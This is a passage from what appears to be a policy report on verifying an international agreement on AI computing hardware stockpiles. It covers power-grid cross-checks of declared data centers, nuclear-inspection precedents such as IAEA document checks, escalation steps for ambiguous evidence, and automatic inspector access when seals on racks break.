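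Electricity records offer a similar check. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing information about a country's power grid with its list of declared data centers to find any it left out. Governments would be reluctant to share the grid information because it is also useful to an attacker. The report proposes a secure computer that would compare the two sides' data without showing either side the other's, although it warns that a cleverly chosen question put to the computer could still reveal too much.

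Nuclear inspectors have caught states by checking their innocent explanations against documents. Syria told the IAEA that some suspect material was for shielding hospital radiation therapy rooms, but Baker recounts that the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. An inspector could check a large CDU order the same way, by comparing its stated purpose with the delivery address, the pipe drawings and the racks the hall is supposed to hold.

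Baker and colleagues list steps for dealing with ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters and partial penalties. There is time to take these steps one by one while transformers are on order, but there may be only four weeks for all of them after a seal breaks, so the agreement needs to set deadlines in advance.

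A stockpile agreement also needs to settle when inspectors may enter a site. Under the IAEA's older rules, inspectors could ask for a special inspection of a suspect site, but in practice they needed credible evidence of a violation first and rarely tried. Countries that accept the newer rules admit inspectors to declared nuclear facilities with two hours' notice instead of 24, or less in exceptional cases. A stockpile agreement could make access automatic whenever a seal breaks or a sealed rack leaves its warehouse without notice, so that inspectors don't spend the first weeks of a rebuild arguing for permission.
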